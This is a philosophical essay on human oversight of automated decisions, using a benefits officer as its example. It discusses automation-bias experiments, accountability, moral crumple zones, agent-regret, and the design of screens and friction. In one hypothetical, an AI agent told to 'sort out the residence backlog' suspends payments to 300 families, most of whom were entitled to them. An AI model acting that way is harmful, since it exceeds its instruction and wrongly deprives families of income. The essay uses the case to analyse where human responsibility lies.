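Sarah Sterz and colleagues give a more precise list of requirements in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

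- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. The officer's "refuse" button has to work.
- **Epistemic access:** she can find out what she needs to know about the system and the situation, including what is in the family's records.
- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and carry it out, which exhaustion might prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** she intends to do what her role is for. An officer who only wants to empty her queue by five o'clock does not meet this condition.

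Felt responsibility is not on the list. It could help produce fitting intentions, but an officer may also intend to protect families simply because she sees that as her job. Experiments can test whether felt responsibility makes a practical difference.

### Does accountability make people check?

People often fail to check even when checking is easy. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the other instruments were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of them. It also failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 in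 the group without it.

Participants with the aid underestimated its accuracy. They thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Evidently, knowing that a machine makes mistakes is not enough to make people look for them. The aid was still useful overall, because the group that had it responded correctly to 89 out of 100 events, compared with 84 for the group without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) to test whether accountability helps. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. If this applies to office work, it will matter what the officer has to answer for, because an agency that questions her only about how many files she closes gives her no extra reason to open them.

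The effect was weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them did not significantly affect their performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This links the feeling itself to checking, but only as a correlation found in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

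Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied what 96 licensed physicians were told about their responsibility. For each of ten written cases, the physicians gave a first diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change their diagnosis if the AI disagreed. One group read that physicians were fully responsible, and another read that physicians shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group had a "dynamic" arrangement, with reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed. The control group had no such intervention.

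| Responsibility arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, but with 24 physicians in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians' confidence a significantly worse guide to their accuracy, while the drop in accuracy was not quite significant. Reminders at the moment of disagreement clearly helped.

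The physicians who received reminders and those who shared responsibility changed their diagnoses about equally often, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The reminders therefore seem to have helped physicians decide when to change their minds. But Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so the reminders may have worked just by making physicians look again. Nobody faced a real penalty either, so the experiment tested the effect of reading about responsibility rather than of having to explain a mistake to a manager or a patient.

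The benefits officer would also need a different procedure to benefit from such reminders. She sees the recommendation before forming an opinion, so there may be no disagreement to trigger a reminder. And in the experiment, if the physician and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis, the physician went straight to the next case.

Accountability can even discourage people from overruling a machine. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the radiology researcher Grayson Baird says that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI, because others will use it against them if they disagree and are wrong. An officer may similarly find it safer to approve a doubtful recommendation than to overrule the software and risk letting a fraudulent claim through.

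*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, offers an explanation for such mixed results. People tend to think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. So an agency that wants more checking should ask officers to explain a random sample of approvals as well as refusals, because asking them to justify only refusals encourages them to approve.

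There are also ways to reduce reliance on wrong advice without making people feel more responsible. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that changing people's incentives significantly reduced overreliance on AI. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research in which accuracy fell to about 31% when a chatbot gave faulty advice, but people who enjoy thinking hard rejected the wrong answers more often. Felt responsibility is therefore one of several possible motives for checking advice, and the evidence that it works is suggestive at best.

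### Taking a decision seriously is not enough

Even a motivated reviewer may not judge independently. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people take part in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 trials, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. After they answered, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

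When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. This happened even though the robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers had reminded them that children might die. Participants said they took the task seriously, and they were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

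They did not abandon their own judgement completely. If they had reversed 58% of their answers regardless of whether these were right, their accuracy would have been about 46%:

0.72 × 0.42 + 0.28 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46

The actual figure was 54% because participants were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. They also had some reason to listen to the robot, since they were unsure of their memories and never learned whether they or the robot had been correct. But the 2024 experiment, which used a scripted robot, suggests that people can care about a decision and still let bad advice change it.

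More recent evidence suggests that some groups resist better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft and then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They also changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still being tested, while the amount of testing made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

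Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task, averaging 77% in practice rounds. The public averaged 52%, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Skill, too, gives only partial protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

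An agency could make its officers decide before they see the recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports this idea. However, participants in the drone simulation also decided first, and most still deferred to the AI. Deciding first can help an officer only if she has enough information to defend her answer.

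### Keeping someone answerable

A rule that requires a person to approve each output may aim to ensure that somebody can answer for the harm. The argument for such a rule runs as follows:

1. If a payment stops wrongly, somebody should answer to the family for it.
2. An officer who approves every decision is available to answer.
3. Therefore requiring her approval ensures that the right person answers.

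The argument's weak point is the inference that the officer is the right person to blame because she is available. Her approval puts her name on record, but it does not give her the control and knowledge that blame requires.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make her morally responsible. An agency that takes away an officer's time and information therefore weakens both her ability to catch errors and her accountability. But an officer who lacks only fitting intentions can be accountable without being an effective safeguard. For example, she is fully accountable if she understands an error and approves it out of contempt for claimants.

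When organisations skip these conditions, the officer may end up in one of Elish's moral crumple zones. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. Blame focused on the operators, although the control room's design had helped to mislead them.

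Medicine may be producing new examples. Researchers quoted in Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* warn that physicians face a "no-win" situation because they are expected to rely on tools they may not fully understand and are still held fully accountable for mistakes.

Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, fear that human overseers will become "moral scapegoats". In one of their experiments, people watched the start of recorded moon landings in a computer game and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right 68% of the time for a human pilot and 58% for an AI pilot, and did not notice that they predicted the AI less well. A supervisor who cannot tell when a system is about to fail has little opportunity to prevent the failure.

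Christen and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that the human decides first and the AI intervenes if it detects a mistake. This would make it clearer that the decision was the human's. But the drone simulation used nearly the same order, and participants usually changed their decisions when the robot disagreed. If the officer reverses her decision whenever the software disagrees, the record will show that she considered the case twice, but the family will be in much the same position as before.

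Felt responsibility is not necessary for this purpose, since an officer who feels none still owes the family an answer. But it may affect whether the family gets one. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability could erode if computers weaken people's sense of moral agency and responsibility. For example, an officer who feels detached may keep poor notes or not report her mistakes.

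### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green takes the criticism further. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require.
2. The policies nevertheless reassure lawmakers and the public.
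3. Because of this reassurance, governments adopt flawed systems without fixing them.
4. Therefore the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate, and they allow agencies and vendors to avoid accountability by pointing to the human reviewer.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* similarly warns that oversight may become a procedural checkpoint, leaving accountability in name only. Green would place more of the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

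Defenders of oversight can challenge the claim that people are unable to do it. The experiments show that people often fail under particular conditions, and the physicians who received reminders did much better than the others. But this only partly answers Green, who asks agencies to provide this kind of evidence. It would count against him only if effective oversight were already common.

A better reply to Green's claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt flawed systems is that a rule's effect depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose software recommends stopping 10,000 payments and is wrong about 500 of them. Officers catch 100 of the errors, so 400 families wrongly lose money. If the agency would otherwise have used the software without reviewers, the rule protects 100 families. If it would otherwise have rejected the software, the rule helped to cause 400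 errors, which would need to be compared with the number officers make when working alone. Green's criticism is convincing where governments approve a system because a human reviewer is promised, but it does not show that removing the reviewer from a system already in use would help.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price want to keep humans in the loop but regulate the person and the machine as one system. They would have lawmakers choose the human's role and then provide what it requires. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and argues that institutions should plan for this, for example by having people make oversight decisions collectively. These proposals are compatible with most of Green's recommendations. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an agency should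 have to prove that its reviewers are effective before using the software.

### Respecting the person affected

Suppose the software never made a mistake. There would be no errors to catch and nobody to blame, but the family might still object to losing its income without any human being having decided that it should. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends this objection for decisions with high stakes and an existing relationship, such as those of a judge or a doctor. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

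1. Every person is entitled to recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall described in 1977 as the respect people are owed simply as persons, whatever their merits.
2. In a high-stakes decision, this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight, meaning that she endorses the decision as her own and appreciates what it will do to this particular life.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
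4. Therefore leaving such decisions to AI denies people the respect they are owed, even when the decisions are correct.

Felt responsibility matters in itself here, not because it leads to better decisions. Susienka writes that making a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold". She doubts that signing off an AI system's output is enough, because reviewers are under pressure to agree and the process distances them from the person affected. An officer who spends ten seconds on a file may be legally involved in the decision without feeling any responsibility for it.

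Distress is not sufficient for bearing the weight of a decision, and probably not necessary. Suppose one officer reads the whole file, considers what losing the payment will mean for the family, and writes a clear letter that she is prepared to defend, but is not upset. Another feels terrible about every stopped payment but never opens the records. The first officer treats the family with far more respect. She understands that she is answerable for the decision, which is also a form of felt responsibility, though a calm one.

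The philosopher Leonard Kahn argues that respect does not require a human decision-maker. In a paper on autonomous weapons in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), he says a weapon can meet a basic standard of respect for human dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would. The weapon must attack only when militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, never target non-combatants, and minimise incidental harm to them. A similar standard for benefits decisions might require software to use the relevant facts, give the family a hearing and stop payments only when the law requires it.

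Leonard Kahn's standard covers how the family is treated, but people also care about attitudes. Suppose two officers send identical letters, but one secretly thinks the family deserves to be poor. Many people would say that this officer fails to respect the family even if nobody finds out. If so, respect depends partly on what the decision-maker thinks. But software that has no attitude towards the family does not despise it, and contempt is worse than having no attitude. Susienka therefore needs the stronger claim that people are owed a positive attitude from someone, which is plausible when a judge sends a defendant to prison but much less so when an office corrects a payment by two pounds.

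Susienka also argues that AI systems judge people as members of statistical groups, when each person deserves to be judged on her own case. This objection applies to some systems more than others. A risk score based on a family's postcode ignores almost everything else about them, but other software can compare the family's own payslips with the rules. Human officers also often rely on generalisations about what fraudulent claimants are like.

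The moral weight argument also has a drawback when the software is more accurate than officers. Suppose officers wrongly stop 800 payments in 10,000 cases and the software wrongly stops 400. Requiring human decisions would then deprive 400 more families of money they are entitled to. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people whom officials have treated unfairly may prefer it. She concludes that something of moral value is lost even then, and that the public should decide which cases deserve a right to a human decision.

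Felt responsibility matters more for a policy with this purpose than it does anywhere else. The law cannot make officers feel responsible, but an agency can make it possible. Nobody can feel responsible for each of 2,880 decisions a day, so the agency could give officers few enough serious cases to think about each family. It could also require them to write the reasons themselves and let them speak to the people affected.

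### When someone has to take over quickly

The case that the feeling of agency matters is strongest when a person must take manual control within seconds. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, and one of them repeatedly pulled its nose up until it stalled. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft crashed less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

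An argument that policy should protect the feeling of agency could start from cases like this:

1. Some policies rely on a person taking over manual control at short notice.
2. Fast manual control requires her to predict the effects of her movements and quickly notice when a result does not match.
3. On the comparator model, the same process of prediction produces the feeling of agency.
4. Long periods of watching a machine weaken this feeling.
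5. Therefore these policies depend on preserving the feeling of agency.

Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) found some support for the claim about watching. In their simulated aircraft task, temporal binding and reported control both fell as automation increased. But even if all the premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. If prediction produces both good control and the feeling of agency, the pilot needs the prediction, and the feeling may only accompany it. A weak feeling could still be a useful warning that she is becoming less able to predict the machine. Before anyone relied on that warning, researchers would have to show that people with weaker binding take over more slowly or make more mistakes when they do.

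File review does not involve this kind of control, because the officer isn't steering anything and a click that takes half a second longer does no harm. If she has noticed that the payroll data belong to another family, she could dictate her refusal to a colleague and protect the family under review just as well. Her feeling of agency over the click is irrelevant to whether she noticed the error.

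The officer's judgement of agency matters because she needs to know what her approval does. If she wrongly believes that another officer will check the file after her, she may see no reason to open it. The remedy is to tell her accurately how the procedure works, for example with a message that the payment will stop as soon as she clicks. A stronger sense of control would make matters worse if her refusals had no effect.

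The table shows how far each purpose depends on the three notions.

| Purpose | Sense of agency | Felt responsibility | Moral accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | The feeling is unnecessary, but the officer needs accurate beliefs about what her decision does | Helpful if it leads her to check; other motives can replace it | Helpful if she must explain her reasoning to an informed audience; harmful if only refusals need defending |
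| Keeping someone answerable | Unnecessary, provided she has control and knowledge | Unnecessary, though it may make her readier to report mistakes | Essential |
| Respecting the person affected | She must understand the decision as her own; the feeling is unnecessary | Essential if the moral weight argument is right | Not enough, since she can be accountable for a decision she never thought about |
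| Taking over manual control in seconds | The feeling may help, or may only accompany the prediction that does | Useful for staying alert beforehand | Unnecessary for the takeover itself |

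## Should felt responsibility match actual responsibility?

An agency that wants its officers to check recommendations may try to make them feel as responsible as possible, but an officer can feel too responsible. Whether she feels too much or too little responsibility depends on what the feeling is compared with, which could be her causal contribution to the family's loss, her moral accountability for it or the duties of her role.

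### Four officers

Suppose four officers each play a part in wrongly stopping payments. Ruth approves a recommendation unread, although she has plenty of time and the record proving the family's entitlement is one click away. Owen compares every record he can see, but an employer has sent false payroll data. Nadia has only an "approve" button, and the payment would stop even if she did nothing. Tom tells an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, to "sort out the residence backlog". The agent suspends payments to 300 families, most of whom never moved.

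| Officer | Causal contribution | Moral accountability | Duties of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who approves without reading | Her refusal would have saved the payment | She is to blame for skipping the check | She broke her duty to check and must now get the payment restored |
| Owen, who checks well and is wrong | His refusal would have saved the payment | He owes an explanation but is not to blame | He met his duty to check and must now get the payment restored |
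| Nadia, who cannot refuse | Little or none, since the payment would have stopped anyway | She is not to blame for the loss, though she may be for keeping quiet about a faulty system | She could not have had a duty to prevent the loss, but may have one to report it |
| Tom, who gives a vague instruction | Large, since the agent would have done nothing without him | He is to blame if he should have foreseen that it might suspend payments | He should have set limits and must now get the suspensions reversed |

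Causal contribution is a poor standard for judging everything these officers might feel. Either Ruth or Owen could have saved the payment by refusing, yet Ruth has a reason to feel guilty that does not apply to Owen. Measures of contribution also conflict for an officer like Ruth.

Fault is not a good standard for everything either. Owen is not at fault, but he still has to get the payment restored, and he should feel that duty as strongly as Ruth does.

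Each part of the feeling is better compared with something different. The belief "I stopped this payment" should match the officer's causal contribution. The sense that "this is mine to put right" should match the duties the officer has now. Guilt, if it should match anything, should match fault. On this view, Owen should feel little or no guilt but a strong sense that he has something to put right, so no single score for felt responsibility can be right for him.

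Tom is the most likely to underestimate his contribution. In the game Didion and colleagues used, people mostly denied causing a movement when they had let the computer choose its direction.

### When guilt is fitting

The case for matching is clearest for guilt:

1. Guilt represents a person as being at fault, so it is fitting only if she is at fault, and only in proportion.
2. People who feel too little guilt tend to evade what they owe.
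3. People who feel too much guilt suffer for things that were not their fault.
4. Therefore people should feel guilty if, and to the extent that, they are at fault.

An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly. In a 2000 paper that Yao calls "now-canonical", the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing an emotion's fittingness with whether it is morally right to feel it. For example, envy of a rival can be fitting because the rival has something good that one lacks, even if it is wrong to be envious.

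Whether guilt is fitting is also separate from whether it is useful. Owen's guilt might make him more thorough for months, but it would still be unfitting because it would represent him as having done wrong when he has not. Ruth's guilt would be fitting even if it left her too upset to work.

This distinction also means that the first premise can show only that guilt would be fitting, not that Ruth ought to feel it, just as nobody is obliged to laugh at a joke because it is funny. The reason she ought to feel guilty has to come from the premises about evasion and suffering.

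The "proportion" in the first premise can only be rough. Susan Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, points out that people can rank some faults as worse than others, but no principle converts a degree of blameworthiness into an amount of guilt. Ruth would feel too little if she felt nothing and too much if she never forgave herself, but many reactions in between are acceptable.

Evasion is a real problem. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their own responsibility by handing a decision to another entity. In one example, after Facebook's advertising system had facilitated anti-Semitic advertisements, the company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity. More guilt among individual employees probably would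 not have changed the company's position. Other things can also stop people from evading their duties. If the family can complain and the agency keeps good records, Ruth may have to restore the payment whether or not she feels guilty.

The premise about suffering is plausible for guilt, but it does not apply to every painful feeling people have about harm that was not their fault. If Owen learned that a family had gone hungry because of his decision and did not care, many people would think less of him.

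### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People feel sorry for the driver, but Williams thought there was still "something special about his relation to this happening" (quoted in Goetze, 2022, *Mind the Gap*). Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. This is sorrow that includes the wish that one's own action had not led to the harm, and it often comes with a willingness to make amends. A bystander may be just as sad about the child but cannot feel agent-regret about the accident.

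Wolf discusses a version with some fault, in which two drivers have neglected to have their brakes checked, making an accident ten percent more likely. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks the drivers deserve equal blame, since only luck separates them. But Wolf also thinks we would be appalled if the driver who killed the child just had his brakes fixed and drove on untroubled, on the grounds that thousands of people are equally careless. If the luckier driver had nightmares and could not drive for weeks, we would worry about his state of mind.

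Wolf also notes that friends should comfort the driver who killed the child by reminding him how limited his fault was. He ought at first to feel bad enough to need comforting, so his friends would not be correcting a mistake he should have avoided.

She explains these reactions by an unnamed virtue that involves being willing to take more responsibility for one's actions and their consequences than an impartial observer would assign. People with this virtue offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. On this view, a colleague who skipped the same check on a correct file would be as much to blame as Ruth, but Ruth has more to do and more to feel bad about.

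Wolf gives two reasons for thinking this is a virtue. First, it resembles generosity, because the person gives more than justice requires. But generosity cannot be the whole explanation, because we expect the person who broke the vase to offer to pay for it, while the same offer from a bystander would be slightly puzzling. Second, people affect one another by accident as well as on purpose, and someone who identifies only with her intentions cuts herself off from the world she shares with others.

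Wolf concedes that this second reason is not so clearly a moral one. Owen may live better if he accepts what he did as part of his life, but that doesn't mean the family can demand this of him. Wolf also denies that taking more responsibility is always better. The right amount depends on the situation, and she leaves open how to work it out.

### Taking responsibility for what an AI system does

The philosopher David Enoch treats taking responsibility as a power that people sometimes have a duty to use, rather than as a virtue. On his view, some events lie at the edge of a person's agency, and she can bring them inside it by taking responsibility for them. *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) also explores the idea that taking responsibility is a "normative power", which would let people change what they owe just by saying so, as they do when they make a promise.

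People cannot make themselves blameworthy by accepting responsibility. Whether Owen or Ruth is to blame depends on who was at fault, not on what either has signed. So an agency cannot transfer blame to its officers by making them tick a box that says "I accept full responsibility for this decision". At most, ticking it could commit them to explaining the decision and helping to correct it.

*Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Owen should tell the family that he made the decision and will get it corrected, and then he should do so. He should not say it was his fault, because that would be false and might draw attention away from the employer who sent the wrong data.

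Goetze's later paper applies this idea to AI. It starts with ordinary cases, such as a child who angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. The parents did not pour the gravy, but people expect them to apologise and help clean up, not just blame the child as a diner at the next table might. Goetze explains this by moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with an AI system because they choose its training data and decide when training is complete. People who deploy the system are entangled because they determine its inputs. Even if none of them is to blame for a harm, they have reasons to apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation and prevent it from happening again.

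This describes Tom's position well. The agent chose to suspend the payments, but it was following his vague instruction and had no other guidance.

A weakness of Goetze's theory is that it makes the reasons stronger when the connection is more important to the person's identity. A devoted official would then owe the 300 families more than one who works only for the salary, even if both gave the same instruction. But the families' claim on Tom does not depend on how he sees himself. Goetze could reply that the role matters regardless of how much the person cares about it. But then what Tom owes would come mostly from the duties of his role rather than from the unclear boundary of his agency.

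In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener relies directly on such duties to define "strict moral answerability". A person is answerable in this sense for a harm if she caused it and had a prior duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything the duty required. The lorry driver is answerable because everyone who drives has a duty to prevent accidents. If he was clearly not at fault, he might just answer that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable, since the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

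Kiener's argument has roughly these steps:

1. When people fail to do what they had a reason to do, the reason does not disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The legal philosopher John Gardner gave the example of a parent who does not take the children to the beach as planned and should take them tomorrow or at least apologise.
2. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting anyone, and his precautions failed, so he too has a reason to do the next best thing.
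3. If he dismissed the child's death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents and harm them further.
4. Answering to the parents is a way to avoid this, so it is at least part of the next best thing.

One objection is that the accident might only create a new duty, like the duty to help an injured stranger, without making the driver responsible for the death. Kiener accepts that the argument is not conclusive and presents strict answerability as the best explanation of the case. Unlike a general duty to help, it explains why the parents seem entitled to hear from this driver in particular.

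If Kiener is right, AI often makes too many people responsible rather than too few. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car speeds up during a brief gap in the fog because of how an engineer designed its software, and skids because its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The engineer and the owner are both answerable, and a smaller contribution weakens a person's duty to answer but doesn't remove it. Similarly, Owen, the software's developers and the managers who chose it might all be answerable for the stopped payment. The family could then receive several explanations and still have no money. Kiener recognises that having so many answerable people is hard to manage in practice. The agency could help by appointing one person to collect the explanations and get the payment restored.

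What Nadia owes is less clear. Kiener does not count an unused backup as a cause, so her click may be the actual cause of the loss even though the software would otherwise have stopped the payment. But she could hardly have had a duty to guard against a loss she could not prevent.

### Is agent-regret a mistake?

If agent-regret were a belief about one's own fault, Owen's would be a mistake. But it is about having caused harm, and he did cause it. One way to distinguish his feelings is to ask what new information ought to change them:

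- If Owen learns that nobody could have detected the false payroll data, any guilt should fade, but he can still regret having stopped the payment.
- If he learns that the payment had already stopped before he clicked, he no longer has a reason for agent-regret, although he may be sorry for the family.
- If he learns that the family had moved abroad after all and was not entitled to the money, he has no wrongful loss to regret.

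Agent-regret is therefore a correct response to something other than fault. Wolf thinks, however, that when someone's fault causes harm, guilt and agent-regret combine in a state that cannot be separated into parts. This may well be true of Ruth, but the test requires only that different discoveries should change her distress in different ways, so she does not need to say how much of it is guilt.

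Williams and Wolf wrote about single accidents. An officer who approves 2,880 recommendations a day, 5% of them wrong, takes part in 144 wrongful decisions a day, which is too many to regret one by one.

### Handing over tragic choices

Danaher argues that people should sometimes bear less responsibility, and feel less of it. Some choices are tragic, meaning that moral obligations conflict and any option leaves one unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients has good reasons for her choice, but she still leaves the other patient to die. Danaher writes that people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, handing it over to someone else, or accepting responsibility and living with the distress.

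Handing the choice to another person may only move the distress. For example, social media companies employ moderators to view traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Danaher assumes that present AI systems do not suffer in this way, so handing them a tragic choice causes less distress. But people get the full benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the result. If they blame whoever decided to use the machine, that person bears the burden again.

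Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves. Most of the officers' decisions fall outside these limits. The family in Owen's case was entitled to the money, so stopping it was a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

Deciding how cautious to make the software is closer to the kind of choice Danaher means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict setting wrongly stops 500 payments and lets 100 fraudulent claims through, while a lenient one wrongly stops 200 and lets 400 through. If the fraud uses up money that other families need, both settings harm somebody.

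One objection is that delegation hides a choice that someone still makes. The software can apply the strict setting to every claim, but a person chose that setting, or chose the goal that led the software to it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision to a machine keep all their responsibility for the outcome. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing up a budget themselves, they are just as responsible when a machine does it for them.

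Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is hard to justify. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field may be right to ask an arbitrator, and the division is then the arbitrator's decision. But both farmers agreed to arbitration and can ask the arbitrator for reasons. The families did not agree to let the software decide, and they may not be able to get reasons from it.

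Danaher also replies that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. If so, people could stop blaming the doctor and let her go on making the choice. Danaher suggests that machines might be needed to break the habit of blame, but this is speculative.

Danaher even thinks that an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because it spares people from having to face the trade-offs. With such a system, though, families cannot object to how the agency weighed their losses against fraud. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, but that does not help a family that later wants to know why its payment stopped. The argument is therefore a good reason for less guilt, but not for less answerability. An official who chose the setting after careful public debate need not torment herself over it, but she should still be able to defend it.

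### Exaggerating for the sake of safety

Others might want people to feel more responsible than they are. If officers who feel more responsible check more carefully, an agency could protect families by making officers feel guiltier than they deserve. An officer's discomfort seems minor compared with a family losing its income.

The evidence that felt responsibility improves checking is only suggestive. Even if it does improve checking, the policy would be unfair to people like Owen and Nadia, who would suffer for errors they could not have prevented, while the managers who could have prevented them might feel nothing. It might also be counterproductive, because officers who blame themselves for every error may be slower to report that the software is at fault.

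It would also often be dishonest. To make Nadia feel responsible for the outcome, the agency would have to suggest that she controls it. If she later found out that the payments would have stopped anyway, she would have good reason to distrust what the agency tells her about its other systems.

If showing officers the false message "No one will check this after you" prevented 100 wrongful stops, that would be a strong reason to use it. But the agency should compare it with an honest message, not with no message. The screen could truthfully show that this family will lose its income on Friday if the officer approves, and that its payroll records are one click away. If the honest message prevented nearly as many errors, the agency would have little reason to deceive officers.

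An agency that uses the honest message directs the officer's attention to what she can do before the payment stops, without telling her that any mistake will be her fault. The agency can thus encourage forward-looking responsibility without exaggerating guilt.

### Designing for felt responsibility

Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions cannot rely on users' automatic feelings. They suggest adding friction, deliberately making a system less smooth to use so that people stop and reflect. They did not test this suggestion, and they caution that their task was much simpler than giving instructions with serious consequences.

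Whether friction helps depends on what the officer can do with it. A pause before approval might lead Ruth to open the file, but it would only give Nadia longer to think about a loss she cannot prevent. Tom needs information more than time. Before acting, the agent could tell him that it plans to suspend 300 payments, list the families and ask whether it should write to them first. Even if this does not make Tom feel more responsible, he will know what his instruction will do, and he will have less of an excuse if he confirms it without looking.

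Faas and colleagues found that felt responsibility fell only when their system left people with a single option. They warn that designers might exploit this by preserving the feeling of responsibility with "pseudo-choices", which give people no real way to improve the outcome. Like Sterz and colleagues, they think oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy laws such as the EU AI Act.

They also write that if a system left only one suitable and one unsuitable action, it would be unreasonable to hold the person responsible. That claim is too strong. Whenever a file has a right answer, either "approve" or "refuse" is suitable and the other is not, yet Ruth had a real choice because she could find out which was which. Two options are enough for someone to be responsible if they have different effects and the person can learn enough to choose well, but even six are not enough if none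 of them can prevent the harm.

All the changes in the table might make an officer feel more responsible, but only some of them give her more control or knowledge.

| Change | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A banner saying "You are responsible for this decision" | No change | No change, unless she was unaware of her duty |
| Her name on the letter to the family | No change | She may hear about mistakes afterwards |
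| A "refuse" button that does nothing | No change | She acquires a false belief |
| A ten-second pause before she can approve | No change | A little more, if she can open the records during the pause |
| A list of everyone an instruction will affect | She can change the instruction in time | She knows who would lose money |
| Twenty minutes per file, and refusals that take effect | She can prevent a wrongful stop | She can read the family's records |

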